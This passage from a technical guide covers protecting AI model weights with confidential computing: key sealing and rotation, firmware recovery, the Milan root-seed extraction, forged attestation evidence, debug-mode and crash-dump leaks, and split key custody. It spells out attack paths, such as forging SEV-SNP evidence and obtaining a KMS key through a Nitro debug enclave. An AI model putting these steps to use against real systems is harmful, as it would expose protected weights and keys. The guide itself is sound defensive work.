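Sealing saves one request to the broker each time the server starts. This saves little time compared with loading 1 TB of weights onto the GPUs, which takes from tens of seconds to over an hour. Sealing also lets the server start while the broker is unreachable, which is a stronger reason to use it and may justify it at a remote site with a poor connection.

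In exchange, the developer can no longer refuse to release the key when the server restarts. If someone finds a serious flaw in the approved guest, a developer who uses a broker can remove a41c... from the policy, and a server that restarts with the old image won't get the key. But if the key is sealed, the host can start the old image on the old chip and unseal it for as long as the hardware works. Encrypting the weights again under a new data key doesn't help, because the host still has the old ciphertext. An expiry date in the sealed file is also weak protection, since the host normally sets the VM's clock.

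For weights valuable enough to need attestation, the server should fetch the data key from the broker at every start rather than seal it locally, and the developer should make the broker reliable enough to support this. Sealing makes more sense for a broker that runs in a TEE, because it has to recover its own secrets after a restart and may have no other service to fetch them from. The developer can also protect one broker's sealed state against rollback more easily than that of 200 inference servers.

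## Rotating and revoking keys after a platform is compromised

An attacker who takes over one of the developer's 200 inference servers may get the 32-byte data key. The developer can refuse to send that server any more keys, but can't take back the one it has.

### Four actions called rotation

Security teams use "rotation" for several actions that protect against different things.

| Action | What it stops | What remains possible |
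|---|---|---|
| Replace the wrapping key | A thief with the old wrapping key can't unwrap data keys created later | The thief can unwrap any old wrapped data key they have copied |
| Replace the data key and re-encrypt the weights | A thief with the old data key can't read the new ciphertext | The thief can read any old ciphertext they have copied |
| Refuse old TCB versions | Machines with known firmware flaws get no more keys | An attacker can use keys that those machines already received |
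| Revoke one machine | That machine gets no more keys | An attacker can use its old keys, or attack another machine |

Replacing only the wrapping key takes the least work, but it is rarely enough after a theft. A host that stole the old wrapping key can still unwrap the copy of the data key that it saved with the ciphertext, so the developer also has to replace every data key that the stolen key protected.

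Re-encryption also can't protect a copy that an attacker already has. Suppose an attacker on a host copies the ciphertext of version 2 and gets the data key for it, K₂. Even if the developer encrypts version 2 again under a new key and deletes every old copy within reach, the attacker can still decrypt the stolen file with K₂. Hosts store the ciphertext by design, so if a data key leaks through a host, the developer should treat that version of the model as stolen.

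A new data key is still useful if the thief has K₂ but not the encrypted file, perhaps because the key leaked from the developer's office. Replacing every copy of the file with one encrypted under the new key can then keep the weights secret. A new key also prevents tampering. AES-GCM uses the same key to create and check tags, so a thief with K₂ can encrypt altered weights that pass the tag check on any server that still accepts K₂. Servers that accept only the new key will reject them.

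### How chip makers recover from a flaw

When a flaw is in the hardware's firmware or microcode, new encryption keys won't help until the developer can tell repaired machines from vulnerable ones. Intel calls the repair process TCB recovery, and Intel's *Software Security Guidance* describes it as adding the latest signed components that make up a new TCB. On both AMD and Intel machines, the process has roughly four steps:

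1. The chip maker fixes the component and gives it a higher security version number.
2. The operator installs the fix on each server.
3. The server gets a certificate for the new version.
4. The developer raises the minimum version in the release policy.

Until step 4, an attacker can keep a server on the old firmware and still receive keys.

Step 3 can lag behind step 2. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's evidence lists both the running version and a separate "reported" version, which determines the signing key. After an update, a server can run the new firmware but still sign for the old version until AMD makes the new certificate available. A policy should test the reported version, so raising the minimum can briefly block a server that has already been updated. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) covers fetching certificates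 for new versions in advance, which should shorten the delay.

The evidence also includes the firmware version at the time the VM started. AMD allows some firmware updates without a reboot, so a VM that started on vulnerable firmware can later report a safe version. A cautious developer would set a minimum for the launch version too.

The minimum microcode version to require differs between processor models. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a flaw that could let a malicious hypervisor corrupt the stack pointer inside a confidential VM. AMD lists the minimum versions in hexadecimal, and the table adds the decimal values.

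| Processor | Minimum microcode version | Date AMD released the platform firmware to server makers |
|---|---|---|
| Milan | DE (222) | 4 September 2025 |
| Milan-X | 47 (71) | 4 September 2025 |
| Genoa | 56 (86) | 15 December 2025 |
| Turin | 51 (81) | 30 June 2025 |

In the worked release policy, line 4 required microcode version 219 or later. The developer would have to raise this to 222 for Milan. But that line would also reject every repaired Milan-X server at version 71, and lowering the minimum to 71 for all servers would admit vulnerable Milan servers, so the policy needs a separate minimum for each processor model.

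Some fixes don't appear as a version number, so a developer who tests only version numbers would miss them. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run code on the security processor, and tells customers to check bit 5 of the platform information in the evidence. Asad and colleagues also describe newer fields that list which mitigations were active at launch and which are active now.

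### AMD's hash chain

Requiring a minimum firmware version gives little protection if old firmware can sign evidence that reports a newer version, as was possible on AMD's first confidential servers. In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) extracted a chip's attestation key through flawed firmware. AMD fixed the firmware, but the chip's key stayed the same across versions, so an attacker could still reinstall the old firmware and extract it.

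SEV-SNP introduced a separate signing key for each version, which AMD calls the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK). Each chip has a permanent secret, the root seed, and applies a hash function to it repeatedly. In a small example where 10 is the highest possible version:

s₁₀ = root seed
s₉ = H(s₁₀)
s₈ = H(s₉)
s₇ = H(s₈)

An attacker who steals s₈ from version 8 of the firmware can hash it once to get s₇, and so can also sign as version 7. To sign as version 9, the attacker would have to find s₉ from its hash, which is infeasible for a secure hash function. Someone with the root seed, however, can calculate every seed in the chain.

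AMD wants new firmware to be able to derive old keys so that an updated server can sign for the previous version while it waits for a certificate. The hash chain for deriving keys starts at version 255 and uses SHA-384, so reaching version 8 takes 247 hashes.

Buhren, Jacob, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, worked out how the chip extends this chain over several components. The chip first applies the hashes for the bootloader's version, then adds eight zero bytes, hashes again, and starts a new chain for the next component. The SEV firmware and the CPU microcode come later.

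An attacker who controls an old bootloader can therefore sign evidence that combines the bootloader's true, low version with version 255 for the firmware and microcode. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues don't consider this a vulnerability, since the evidence still shows the old bootloader. But a policy that tests only the firmware and microcode versions, as line 4 of the worked policy does, would accept this evidence, so line 4 also needs a minimum bootloader version.

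### The EPYC Milan root seed

The scheme depends on the root seed staying secret. Shen and Qin (2026) report in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that they used software alone to extract it from an EPYC 7413, a processor from Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attack requires administrator control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware in its flash memory, which a server's remote management controller may provide. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker with this access. With the seed, they could forge valid evidence for any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released.

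The attack first uses MilanLaunchy to run the attacker's code on the security processor through an old, flawed bootloader, then uses BadFuse to recover the seed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 January | Shen and Qin report MilanLaunchy to AMD |
| 30 January | AMD asks them to delay publication from 24 February to 12 May, because a line of workstation processors is also affected |
| 8 April | Shen and Qin report BadFuse |
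| 29 April | AMD replies that its internal expert sees no need for action |
| 12 May | AMD publishes a bulletin on MilanLaunchy |

In a reply that Shen and Qin reproduce, AMD points out that BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which uses a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. AMD's bulletin *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls this a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and says it isn't possible on modern firmware, but does not mention the seed.

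This is true of a server running modern firmware, but the attacker chooses the firmware. According to Shen and Qin, Milan doesn't stop a host from reinstalling the old bootloader. In 2021, AMD raised the bootloader's version number so that an attacker on the old version couldn't derive newer keys. Shen and Qin consider that effective against MilanLaunchy by itself. Extracting the root seed defeats it, and AMD's reply doesn't explain how customers should treat a chip whose seed an attacker already has.

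Shen and Qin's central claim is believable, although their paper is recent and they tested only one processor model. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues had already obtained equivalent secrets from a Milan chip in 2021, with physical access and about $42 of equipment, and derived its signing keys for every possible version. Shen and Qin have also published their code, so others can check or use the result.

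Newer AMD chips may be safer, because Shen and Qin found that Zen 4 and Zen 5, the designs used in Genoa and Turin, include a check that blocks the flaw behind MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin don't show whether those chips would protect the seed if an attacker found another way to run code on the security processor.

### Why a higher minimum version fails on affected chips

If the developer responds by raising the minimum version, an attacker with a Milan chip's root seed can still get the data key. The attacker calculates the signing key for the new minimum version and signs a report containing the approved launch measurement, debug mode off, the broker's nonce and the attacker's own public key. AMD's certificate for that chip and version is genuine, so the signature verifies, and the broker encrypts the data key to the attacker's public key.

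In the worked policy, only the list of approved chips still restricts this attacker. If the seed came from a server the attacker bought, the chip isn't on the list and the broker refuses to release the key. But if the attacker was an administrator of an approved host, the forged evidence contains an approved chip identifier, and the attacker can produce that evidence on a laptop long after losing access to the server.

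The root seed is permanent, so no firmware update can restore trust in that chip. The developer also cannot tell from attestation whether someone extracted the seed before the current owner bought the server. For weights that need protection from the host, the safest response is to refuse all Milan chips.

AMD uses a different root certificate for each processor generation, as Buhren, Jacob and colleagues note, so the verifier can stop accepting the Milan certificate. This is better than checking the processor model in the report, because a forger can write any model there.

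### Valid signatures from physical attacks

TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two attacks disclosed in 2025, create a similar problem on machines the attacker owns. Both use a device placed between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Intel's SGX and TDX keep an attestation key in main memory, so an attacker who can read that memory can steal the key and forge evidence. The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that forged evidence with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its certificate revocation lists in November 2025 and told verifiers to refresh their saved copies, because a verifier with an old copy would still accept the bot's evidence.

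### Endorsing known machines

Sakurai, who works for the Japanese company Acompany, proposed TEE Anchor in September 2026 as a way to recognise machines in protected buildings. An organisation that runs servers, such as a bank or cloud provider, vouches for each one:

1. The organisation takes the chip identifier from evidence or certificates that it has checked against the chip maker's root certificate.
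2. It signs a certificate containing that identifier and publishes it.
3. During attestation, the verifier performs all its usual checks, then compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate.
4. If a machine leaves the organisation or an attacker compromises it, the organisation adds its certificate to a revocation list.

An attacker who forges evidence with a key extracted from their own server fails at step 3, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the wrong chip. The organisation can also revoke a machine without waiting for AMD or Intel.

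In Sakurai's prototype, the extra check took only about 5.2 ms on Intel TDX and 5.5 ms on SGX, and registering a machine took between 5.7 and 7.1 ms. Administration takes more work, because someone has to protect the signing key, record every machine that arrives or leaves, and distribute the certificates. Sakurai leaves the problem of distributing them efficiently to others.

For a developer with 200 servers, the approved-chip list in the worked policy does much the same job as TEE Anchor. TEE Anchor makes more sense when several hosts run the servers and replace them often, because each host can maintain its own certificates. Intel's platform ownership endorsements work similarly but cover only SGX and TDX. TEE Anchor also supports AMD's chips and Arm's design, although Sakurai had to test the Arm version in an emulator.

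The certificate proves which organisation claims to manage a machine, so the developer has to trust that organisation's locks, staff and suppliers. The certificate does not protect against the organisation's own technicians.

The Milan attack contradicts another of Sakurai's assumptions, that attestation can detect any known firmware exploit. A host administrator could extract an endorsed server's seed and forge evidence with the right identifier, and TEE Anchor would accept that evidence until the organisation revoked the certificate.

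Some cloud providers sign AMD evidence with a provider key instead of the chip's own key. Asad and colleagues say that certificates for the provider key don't contain the chip identifier, so the developer may be unable to check or revoke individual servers. The certificate does identify the cloud provider, and Sakurai accepts that identification as a form of endorsement.

### An incident procedure

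Suppose the developer discovers that an attacker had administrator access to 12 of the 200 hosts. The order of the response matters because a new data key is wasted if the broker sends it to a machine the attacker still controls.

1. **Stop releases.** Remove the 12 chips from the approved list, or block the key's path entirely if more hosts may be affected. The block has to apply where the key is released, since tokens that the verifier has already issued may remain valid for hours. Ask the hosts to shut down the affected VMs, which still have the data key in memory.
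2. **List the exposed keys.** Search the broker's logs for every key released to the 12 chip identifiers since the attacker could first have had access. Searching by network address would miss forged requests from elsewhere. If any of the released secrets was a wrapping key, add every data key under it. Where the logs are incomplete, assume that the attacker got every key those machines could request.
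3. **Repair the machines and raise the floor.** Install the fixed firmware, obtain new certificates and raise the minimum versions. If an attacker may have extracted a root seed, remove the chip permanently.
4. **Re-encrypt.** On a machine that the attacker never reached, encrypt the current weights under a new data key. Store it at a new path with the stricter policy, and delete the old key from the broker once no server needs it.
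5. **Restart.** Start approved VMs on the remaining servers, have each fetch the new key, and check the logs for machines still requesting the old one.

The developer also has to replace any other secrets the VMs had, such as TLS keys. Sealed copies of the old data key will still exist after all five steps.

Encryption itself is quick for the 1 TB model. The estimate below uses the 13.9 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured for AES-GCM on one core, and assumes encryption runs as fast as decryption. The storage and network rates are assumptions.

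| Task | Rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypt and encrypt again on one core | 13.9 GB/s for each | 2.4 min |
| Read the old file and write the new one at the same time | 1 GB/s | 17 min |
| Send one copy to the host's site | 10 Gbit/s | 13 min |
| Copy it to all 200 servers from shared storage | 100 Gbit/s in total | 4.4 hours |
| Load the weights onto the GPUs | Depends on the loader | 2 to 75 min |

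The encryption happens while the file is being read and written, so it adds almost nothing to the 17 minutes. A developer who expects to re-encrypt in an emergency should therefore spend money on the storage network before buying more processor cores. The first server could be running again after a little over half an hour, and the whole fleet after about five hours with the fast loader. These times exclude firmware updates, which could easily take longer.

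If the attacker already has the old ciphertext and its key, those five hours don't make version 2 secret again. It may then be better to put the effort into protecting version 3, unless tampering is a concern.

### Between disclosure and a patched fleet

Hosts can learn about a flaw before the developer does. For the stack-pointer flaw, AMD released standalone microcode on 14 July 2025 but didn't publish its bulletin until 15 January 2026. AMD added the minimum versions for attestation to the bulletin on 27 February. A developer who waited for those values would have kept the old minimum for another six weeks, although the last two digits of the listed microcode versions already matched them.

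The delay gives honest operators time to install the fix, but it also gives a dishonest operator time to study the update before developers know to require it.

The sequence was similar for a flaw in how AMD chips checked microcode signatures. AMD fixed the flaw on 17 December 2024, and it was disclosed on 3 February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability* (2025). AMD said some platforms also needed new SEV firmware before their attestation evidence could show the fix.

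Intel's defaults can make the delay much longer. Its verifiers compare evidence with collateral, which is signed data listing the current security versions. Intel releases new collateral under the "early" setting 12 months before it reaches the "standard" setting, which is the default. A developer who keeps the default could therefore continue accepting a vulnerable machine for a year after stricter data was available.

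Operators can also extend the period themselves. Intel describes a grace period in which they download the old collateral the day before its replacement appears and use it until it expires, typically after 30 days. A developer who wants to enforce the new minimum immediately should fetch the collateral directly instead of accepting a copy from the host. Intel Trust Authority also provides claims that a release policy can test, covering the machine's TCB status and date and any outstanding security advisories.

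Intel justifies grace periods on the grounds that a service without one could cut off a large share of its users because their machines aren't yet up to date. This is a good reason for a service that depends on thousands of other people's computers, but a weaker one for model weights, because the broker releases the key only when a server starts. If the developer raises the minimum on the day of disclosure, all 200 servers keep running, and the operator can update them 20 at a time. The main drawback is that if a server crashes before its update, it can't load the model again until the operator updates it.

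Servers still running remain vulnerable until their turn, so the developer should start with the hosts it trusts least. If an exploit is already public, shutting down every vulnerable server may be worth the outage.

Raising the minimum too early can also lock out healthy machines, sometimes because the chip maker made a mistake. Intel once had to correct collateral that required a stricter kind of microcode update than necessary for several processor types. Testing the new policy on one updated server of each type would catch this before it affects the fleet.

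Developers should rehearse these updates, because new flaws appear regularly. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed another software attack on SEV-SNP. It let a malicious host read a confidential VM's memory and forge its attestation evidence (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*).

Intel ends general security updates for each processor on a set date, after which it may offer extended servicing for a fee. If a processor has an unfixed flaw that exposes keys, raising the minimum version doesn't help, and the developer has to remove that processor model from the release policy.

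## Leaks through logs, crash dumps and debug access

An approved server can pass every attestation test and then print its data key to a log that the host can read. The 32-byte key is only 44 characters long in base64, a common text encoding. Because the host already stores the encrypted weights, an attacker with access to the host can read the key from the log and decrypt them without forging evidence or breaking into a TEE.

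### Where copies appear during one server start

The table follows the data key and the decrypted weights of the 1 TB model through one server start, with debug mode off.

| Place | What may be there | Does it leave the TEE? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | A key in the container's settings | Yes, if it is in the settings that the host passes in. A variable that the guest sets after attestation stays inside, but child processes inherit it |
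| Command lines | A key given as a program option | Same as above, and other programs in the guest can usually read it |
| Broker logs | The released key, if the broker logs its replies in full | The log is on the broker's machine, outside the guest's TEE from the start |
| Temporary files | The key or decrypted chunks | Only if the guest writes them unencrypted to host storage |
| Swap | Any page of guest memory | Only if the guest swaps to a disk without encrypting it |
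| Error traces | Values of variables, possibly including the key | Yes, if the program prints them, because its output normally goes to the host's logs |
| Caches of converted or quantised weights | A complete, usable model | Only if the cache is unencrypted on host storage |
| GPU diagnostics | Driver state and possibly parts of GPU memory | When someone exports the file, for example to send it to the vendor |
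| Telemetry | Measurements, and sometimes error text or user requests | Yes, by design |
| Core dumps | The memory of one process, with the key and any buffered weights | If the guest saves the dump to host storage or sends it to a crash-reporting service |
| Kernel dumps | Potentially all of the guest's main memory | Same as core dumps |
| Snapshots | The disk's contents, and sometimes memory | Yes, but private memory appears only as ciphertext |

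A cache of converted weights is the most damaging leak because a thief can use it without a key. Some inference programs can save a quantised copy to speed up the next start. If the original stores each weight in 16 bits, a 4-bit copy of the 1 TB model takes up about 250 GB. The loader should encrypt such copies, as Schnabl and colleagues' design does before the quantised model leaves the TEE.

Disk encryption helps only if the host can't choose the key. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Edgelesssys/Contrast package* lists a 2025 flaw in Edgeless Systems' Contrast. A malicious host could supply a specially prepared encrypted volume, and the guest would open it and write secret data to it under a key the attacker knew. The attack worked because the disk format, LUKS2, doesn't authenticate the volume's metadata. For temporary files and caches, a guest can avoid this by creating a new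 volume with a new random key at each start.

### A secret in the default logs

Contrast also leaked a secret through its logs. At startup, its initializer obtains a workload secret, which applications can use for encrypted storage and for their connection to Vault. According to OSV's *Contrast workload secrets leak to logs on INFO level* (2025), the initializer printed this secret to its error output at the default "info" log level, and Kubernetes saved it in the logs.

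Any Kubernetes user with permission to read the pods' logs could see the secret, and so could the cloud provider if it had access to the log storage. Attestation couldn't detect the problem, because the initializer was approved software with the correct measurement.

Edgeless Systems fixed the leak in version 1.8.1 but didn't carry the fix over to its main line of code, so the leak returned in version 1.9.0 and remained until 1.12.2, according to GitLab's *Contrast leaks workload secrets to logs on INFO level* (2025). Updating the software doesn't remove secrets from old logs. Corgea's *Contrast leaks workload secrets to logs on INFO level*, a copy of the second advisory, says that users must also treat their encrypted storage and Vault integration as compromised and rebuild the Contrast cluster from scratch.

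### How evidence shows debug mode

Debug modes let programmers inspect software that a TEE would otherwise hide. They also let the host inspect it, so the attestation evidence has to show whether debugging is on.

| Platform | Sign of debugging in the evidence | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro Enclaves | The registers that identify the image contain only zeros | Read the enclave's console |
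| AMD SEV-SNP | Bit 19 of the guest policy is 1 | Ask the firmware to decrypt the VM's memory and registers |
| Intel TDX | Bit 0 of the VM's attributes is 1 | Read the VM's memory and processor state through the TDX module |
| NVIDIA GPUs | The verifier's result includes a debug status | Use debugging or profiling tools that confidential mode normally blocks |

On SEV-SNP and TDX, the debug setting is separate from the launch measurement. The approved image has the measurement a41c... whether debugging is on or off, so a policy that tests only the measurement would also release the key to a VM in debug mode, whose memory the host can read. The policy needs a separate test for debug mode, like line 5 of the worked policy.

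Developers who reuse a policy written for AMD's older SEV design may get the debug test backwards. Setting bit 0 in an SEV policy forbids debugging, while setting bit 19 in an SEV-SNP policy allows it.

A debug VM can leak secrets even if nobody attacks it. *KVM*, a 2025 Linux patch by AMD engineer Lendacky, helps diagnose failed guests. If the guest policy allows debugging, Linux's hypervisor has the firmware decrypt the guest's saved registers and prints some of them in the host's kernel log. Linux's maintainers have since accepted the patch. For the older design, the Linux kernel documentation's *Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* describes a command that decrypts a region of guest memory, so an attacker isn't limited to what fits in registers.

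Intel says that a TDX VM can use debug features only if they were authorised when the VM was created. But the host creates the VM, so this protects the weights only if the release policy rejects VMs with debugging on. QEMU, a program that runs VMs on Linux, lists support for TDX's debug mode as future work. The missing support doesn't help much against a hostile host, which can run its own software.

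NVIDIA's GPUs have a developer mode called DevTools, which resembles confidential mode but leaves profiling tools available. The release policy should accept only full confidential mode with debugging disabled, and the developer should test that it rejects a GPU in DevTools mode.

### What happens when Nitro's zeros enter a policy

AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* explains that an enclave started with the option `--debug-mode` or `--attach-console` produces an attestation document whose registers are all zeros. AWS says this document can't be used for attestation, because the zeros don't identify any image. But KMS will still compare the zeros with whatever value the key policy contains.

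Anjuna, whose tutorial starts with such a policy, warns that debug enclaves should never get production secrets. A developer could also add the zeros by accident. Suppose a production enclave fails, and the developer restarts it with the console attached to see the error. KMS no longer releases the data key, so the developer copies the new PCR0 value, 96 zeros, into the policy. The enclave starts, and nobody removes the zeros.

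Someone who controls the parent instance can then get the data key:

1. They build an enclave image that requests the data key and prints it.
2. They start the image with `--debug-mode` on the parent instance, whose role the policy accepts.
3. The Nitro Hypervisor signs an attestation document with zeros in PCR0 and the image's public key.
4. KMS finds the value it expects and encrypts the data key to that public key.
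5. The enclave decrypts the data key and prints it on the console.

Any enclave image is accepted. Prowler's *No Nitro Enclave debug-mode attestation observed against this KMS key* describes a debug enclave that calls KMS as equivalent to having no enclave.

The sources disagree about the values in debug mode of PCR3 and PCR4, which identify the parent instance's role and ID. AWS says that all registers are zeros, whereas Anjuna says that these two keep their normal values. Prowler's description fits Anjuna's better, since it lists only PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 as zeros. If Anjuna is right, a policy that tests only PCR3 accepts debug enclaves even when it requires a nonzero value. AWS recommends testing PCR3 together with PCR8, which identifies the image's signing certificate. That combination should reject debug enclaves whether AWS or Anjuna is right about PCR3, because both say that PCR8 is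 zero in debug mode.

Prowler's check searches CloudTrail for debug enclaves that called KMS in the last 90 days and flags the keys involved. By default it examines at most 5,000 events, which may be too few for a busy account. It also can't detect a policy that contains zeros until someone has used it, so developers should also search the policies for zeros.

### Commands, logs and file copies requested by the host

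Even with debug mode off, the host can get the weights if it can make the guest send them. Kubernetes operators routinely open a shell in a container, read its logs and copy files. In Confidential Containers, requests for these operations reach the guest through the untrusted host, so the agent policy should restrict them.

| Request from the host | What can go wrong | Safe setting | Cost to operators |
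|---|---|---|---|
| Run a command | A shell inside the container can read the key and the weights | Deny | No shell in a failing container |
| Stream logs | The host receives everything the program prints | Deny, or allow only redacted output | Less detail about errors |
| Copy a file into the guest | A replaced program or setting can send secrets out | Allow only the files and locations needed at startup | Other changes require a new image or a restart |

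Kubernetes' usual copy command runs an archiving program inside the container, so denying commands also stops the host from copying files out this way.

NVIDIA says that its design protects against standard debugging and administrative tools attached to the workload. Memory encryption alone can't provide that protection, because a shell inside the guest can read memory after decryption, so NVIDIA tells users to attach an agent policy to each workload. Its threat model doesn't cover data that the application logs, so sensitive data can still leak through logs even under a strict agent policy.

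The file-copy rule is easy to get wrong, as shown by the Kata flaw that let hosts overwrite programs. GitLab lists a similar 2026 flaw in Contrast's generated policies. That flaw could let a host trick the workload into disclosing sensitive data.

### Crash dumps and the 2023 Microsoft key theft

A crash dump is a copy of memory that a system saves for debugging when a program or kernel fails. The theft of a Microsoft key that signed login tokens is a well-known warning about dumps, although nobody has proved that a dump caused it. The key was not used to encrypt data, and Microsoft was not using a TEE.

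In 2023, a hacking group called Storm-0558, which investigators linked to China, used the key to forge tokens and read email at 22 organisations. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) gave this account:

1. A signing system crashed in April 2021, and a software fault left the key in the crash dump.
2. Microsoft moved the dump from an isolated production network to a debugging environment on its corporate network.
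3. Its scanners failed to detect the key.
4. The attackers took over an engineer's account that had access to the debugging environment.

In March 2024, Microsoft added a correction saying that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It still thought the most likely explanation was that operational errors had let the key leave the secure environment, and that the attackers then got it from a debugging environment. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that Microsoft had no evidence or logs showing the key in a dump, and concluded that Microsoft didn't know how the attackers got it. Microsoft had told the board in November 2023 that its original account was inaccurate, four months before correcting it publicly.

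The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often dumps leak keys. Microsoft no longer had the logs that might have shown the theft. The key dated from 2016 and still worked in 2023, although the Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft now prohibits staff from moving crash dumps out of the production environment.

### Countermeasures and their costs

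The safest option is to disable core and kernel dumps in the measured image. If the launch measurement covers the files or boot options that disable them, the host can't turn dumps back on without failing attestation. But operators then have only the logs to diagnose a crash, and may have to wait for the fault to happen again.

**Encrypted dumps** preserve more information. The developer puts a public key in the image and keeps the private key on an offline computer. When a program crashes, the guest envelope-encrypts the dump with the public key before writing it to host storage. For a kernel crash, Linux normally starts a small second kernel to save the dump, so that kernel has to do the encryption and be included in the measurement. Investigating a crash takes longer because someone has to transfer the dump to the offline computer. That computer needs as much protection as the weights,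 since the dump may contain the data key.

**Redaction inside the TEE** removes secrets before log messages reach the host. A filter that searches for secrets can miss them, because a random key has no recognisable pattern. Microsoft reported finding limitations in its scanning tools after the theft. Allowing only a fixed list of messages is safer. The guest might send only an error code, a time and a few numbers, such as "chunk 8,214 failed authentication". But when something unexpected goes wrong, these messages may lack the detail that operators need.

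**Short-lived keys** limit what someone can do with an old log or dump. They work well for access tokens and for the temporary key pair that the guest uses to receive the data key, but not for the data key itself, because the host keeps the old ciphertext and a leaked data key can still decrypt it. Servers also have to renew their credentials more often, and an outage at the service that issues them can stop a server from loading the model.

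**Memory wiping** means overwriting the data key as soon as the loader has finished with it. A server that runs for a month may need the key only for the first few minutes, and wiping it then keeps it out of later dumps. The loader must also erase the expanded key that AES uses, which takes up 240 bytes for a 256-bit key and is enough to recover the original. To reload the weights, the server must request the key again.

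Wiping a key from memory is unreliable in garbage-collected languages. In Python, a program can't normally overwrite a `bytes` value, and converting the key to text creates another copy. In Java, the runtime may move an object and leave its old contents behind until something else overwrites them. A small loader in C or Rust gives the developer more control but adds another component to write and audit. The developer still has to use a wiping function that the compiler won't remove as unnecessary. Wiping can't erase copies that have already reached swap, a log or a dump, and it doesn't protect the weights in GPU memory.

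**Canary secrets** are fake secrets that developers use to find leaks. Before each release, a developer can start a test server with a known data key, crash the server in several ways, and search every log, dump and disk for the key in raw, hexadecimal and base64 form. This test would probably have caught both versions of the Contrast leak. A developer can also place a decoy key in the broker at a path that no real server uses and set an alarm to go off when anyone requests it. The tests take time to maintain and may miss leaks that occur only in production.

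**Separate keys for test and production** limit the harm from debugging mistakes. If only the test key's policy accepts debug enclaves, forgetting to remove that permission exposes only test weights. The two keys should have different wrapping keys and different administrators where possible. The developer then has to maintain two sets of policies, and the test model must be similar enough to the real one to reproduce its faults.

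### Debugging a failing production model

Protections that hide a model from the host also make failures harder to diagnose. Shutemov (2023) addresses this conflict in a Linux change for TDX. A normal TDX guest should stop as quickly and safely as possible after certain memory faults, because a hostile hypervisor may have caused them. But a guest that stops immediately can't print an error trace. The change relaxes this requirement only for guests in debug mode, so they can produce a useful trace before they stop.

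Developers can follow the same principle with model weights by making a server either debuggable or eligible for the production key, but never both. Suppose the 1 TB model crashes on one of the 200 servers. The developer could investigate in this order:

1. Check the error codes and other permitted log messages, then see whether the fault follows the server, the image or the model version.
2. Reproduce the fault on a debug VM, using the test key and a model with the same structure but random weights.
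3. If that fails, build an image with extra diagnostics but no shell or raw memory output. Have a second person review it, then add its measurement to the production policy for a limited time.
4. If the fault still can't be explained, decrypt a crash dump on the offline computer, or run the real weights with full debugging on a machine in the developer's own secured building.

The second step should find many faults in memory management, drivers and communication between GPUs, because these rarely depend on the values of the weights. It is less likely to find numerical errors that occur only in the trained model. Some faults also depend on a particular user's request, which the developer may not have permission to record.

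This process can take days, whereas with a shell on the failing server the developer might have found the cause in minutes. The developer can shorten the outage by keeping the previous approved image ready and switching back to it during the investigation, provided that image has no known security flaw. Turning on debug mode for a production server would be faster, but the host could then read the same memory as the developer. If that server had already received the key, the developer would have to treat that version of the model as exposed.

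## Splitting custody of the key between developer and host

An administrator who can read the model's data key in the broker can get it without searching a server's logs or turning on its debug mode. To reduce this risk, the developer can split the key into parts that are useless on their own, keep one part, and give another to the host or an outside company.

Splitting custody of the key protects against one dishonest employee, a break-in at one key store, or a legal order that forces one party to hand over what it has. Insiders are a standard concern. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 security controls to protect model weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. Protection against legal orders depends more on where the parties are, because a court with authority over both can order each to hand over its share.

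Splitting the key also protects only the copy of the model the developer sends out. The developer probably has plaintext weights on its training cluster, and an insider there could copy them without a key. Whoever encrypts the weights temporarily has the whole data key, so the developer should encrypt them on an isolated machine and erase the key after splitting it.

### NVIDIA's division of roles

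In its reference architecture, NVIDIA lists what each party controls and what the others should not trust it with.

| Party | What it controls | What it may not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights and their encryption, contents of the guest image, key-release policy | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
| Enterprise data owner | Rules for data handling and retention, list of approved users | Plaintext weights, model keys or model internals |
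| Platform operator | Physical hosts, firmware updates, VM launch, network and storage | Plaintext weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
| Confidential-computing software provider | Guest startup code, attestation client, measurement tools | Production model keys, unless it also runs a trusted key-release service |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier and release policies, key store | Administration of the host or VM, by default |

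In the Kubernetes version, NVIDIA also keeps the key-release authority away from administering the cluster and its machines by default.

These roles separate the people who run the servers from the people who release the key, but the key is not split, so a dishonest administrator at the key-release authority can still give it away. The exception for the software provider also concentrates power, because one company could then write the measurement tools and decide which measurements qualify for the key.

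The host may have more influence over key release than the table implies. According to NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, the software provider and the platform operator control the guest, its runtime policy and Trustee's configuration, and changes to these can alter the key-release decision. The operator could therefore help decide who gets a model key, even though it may not have one itself. If the developer keeps part of the key on its own broker, the operator can't make that decision alone.

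Giving the host the other part is compatible with NVIDIA's table, as long as that part reveals nothing about the key. The host could refuse to release its part, but it can already switch the server off, so the developer loses little.

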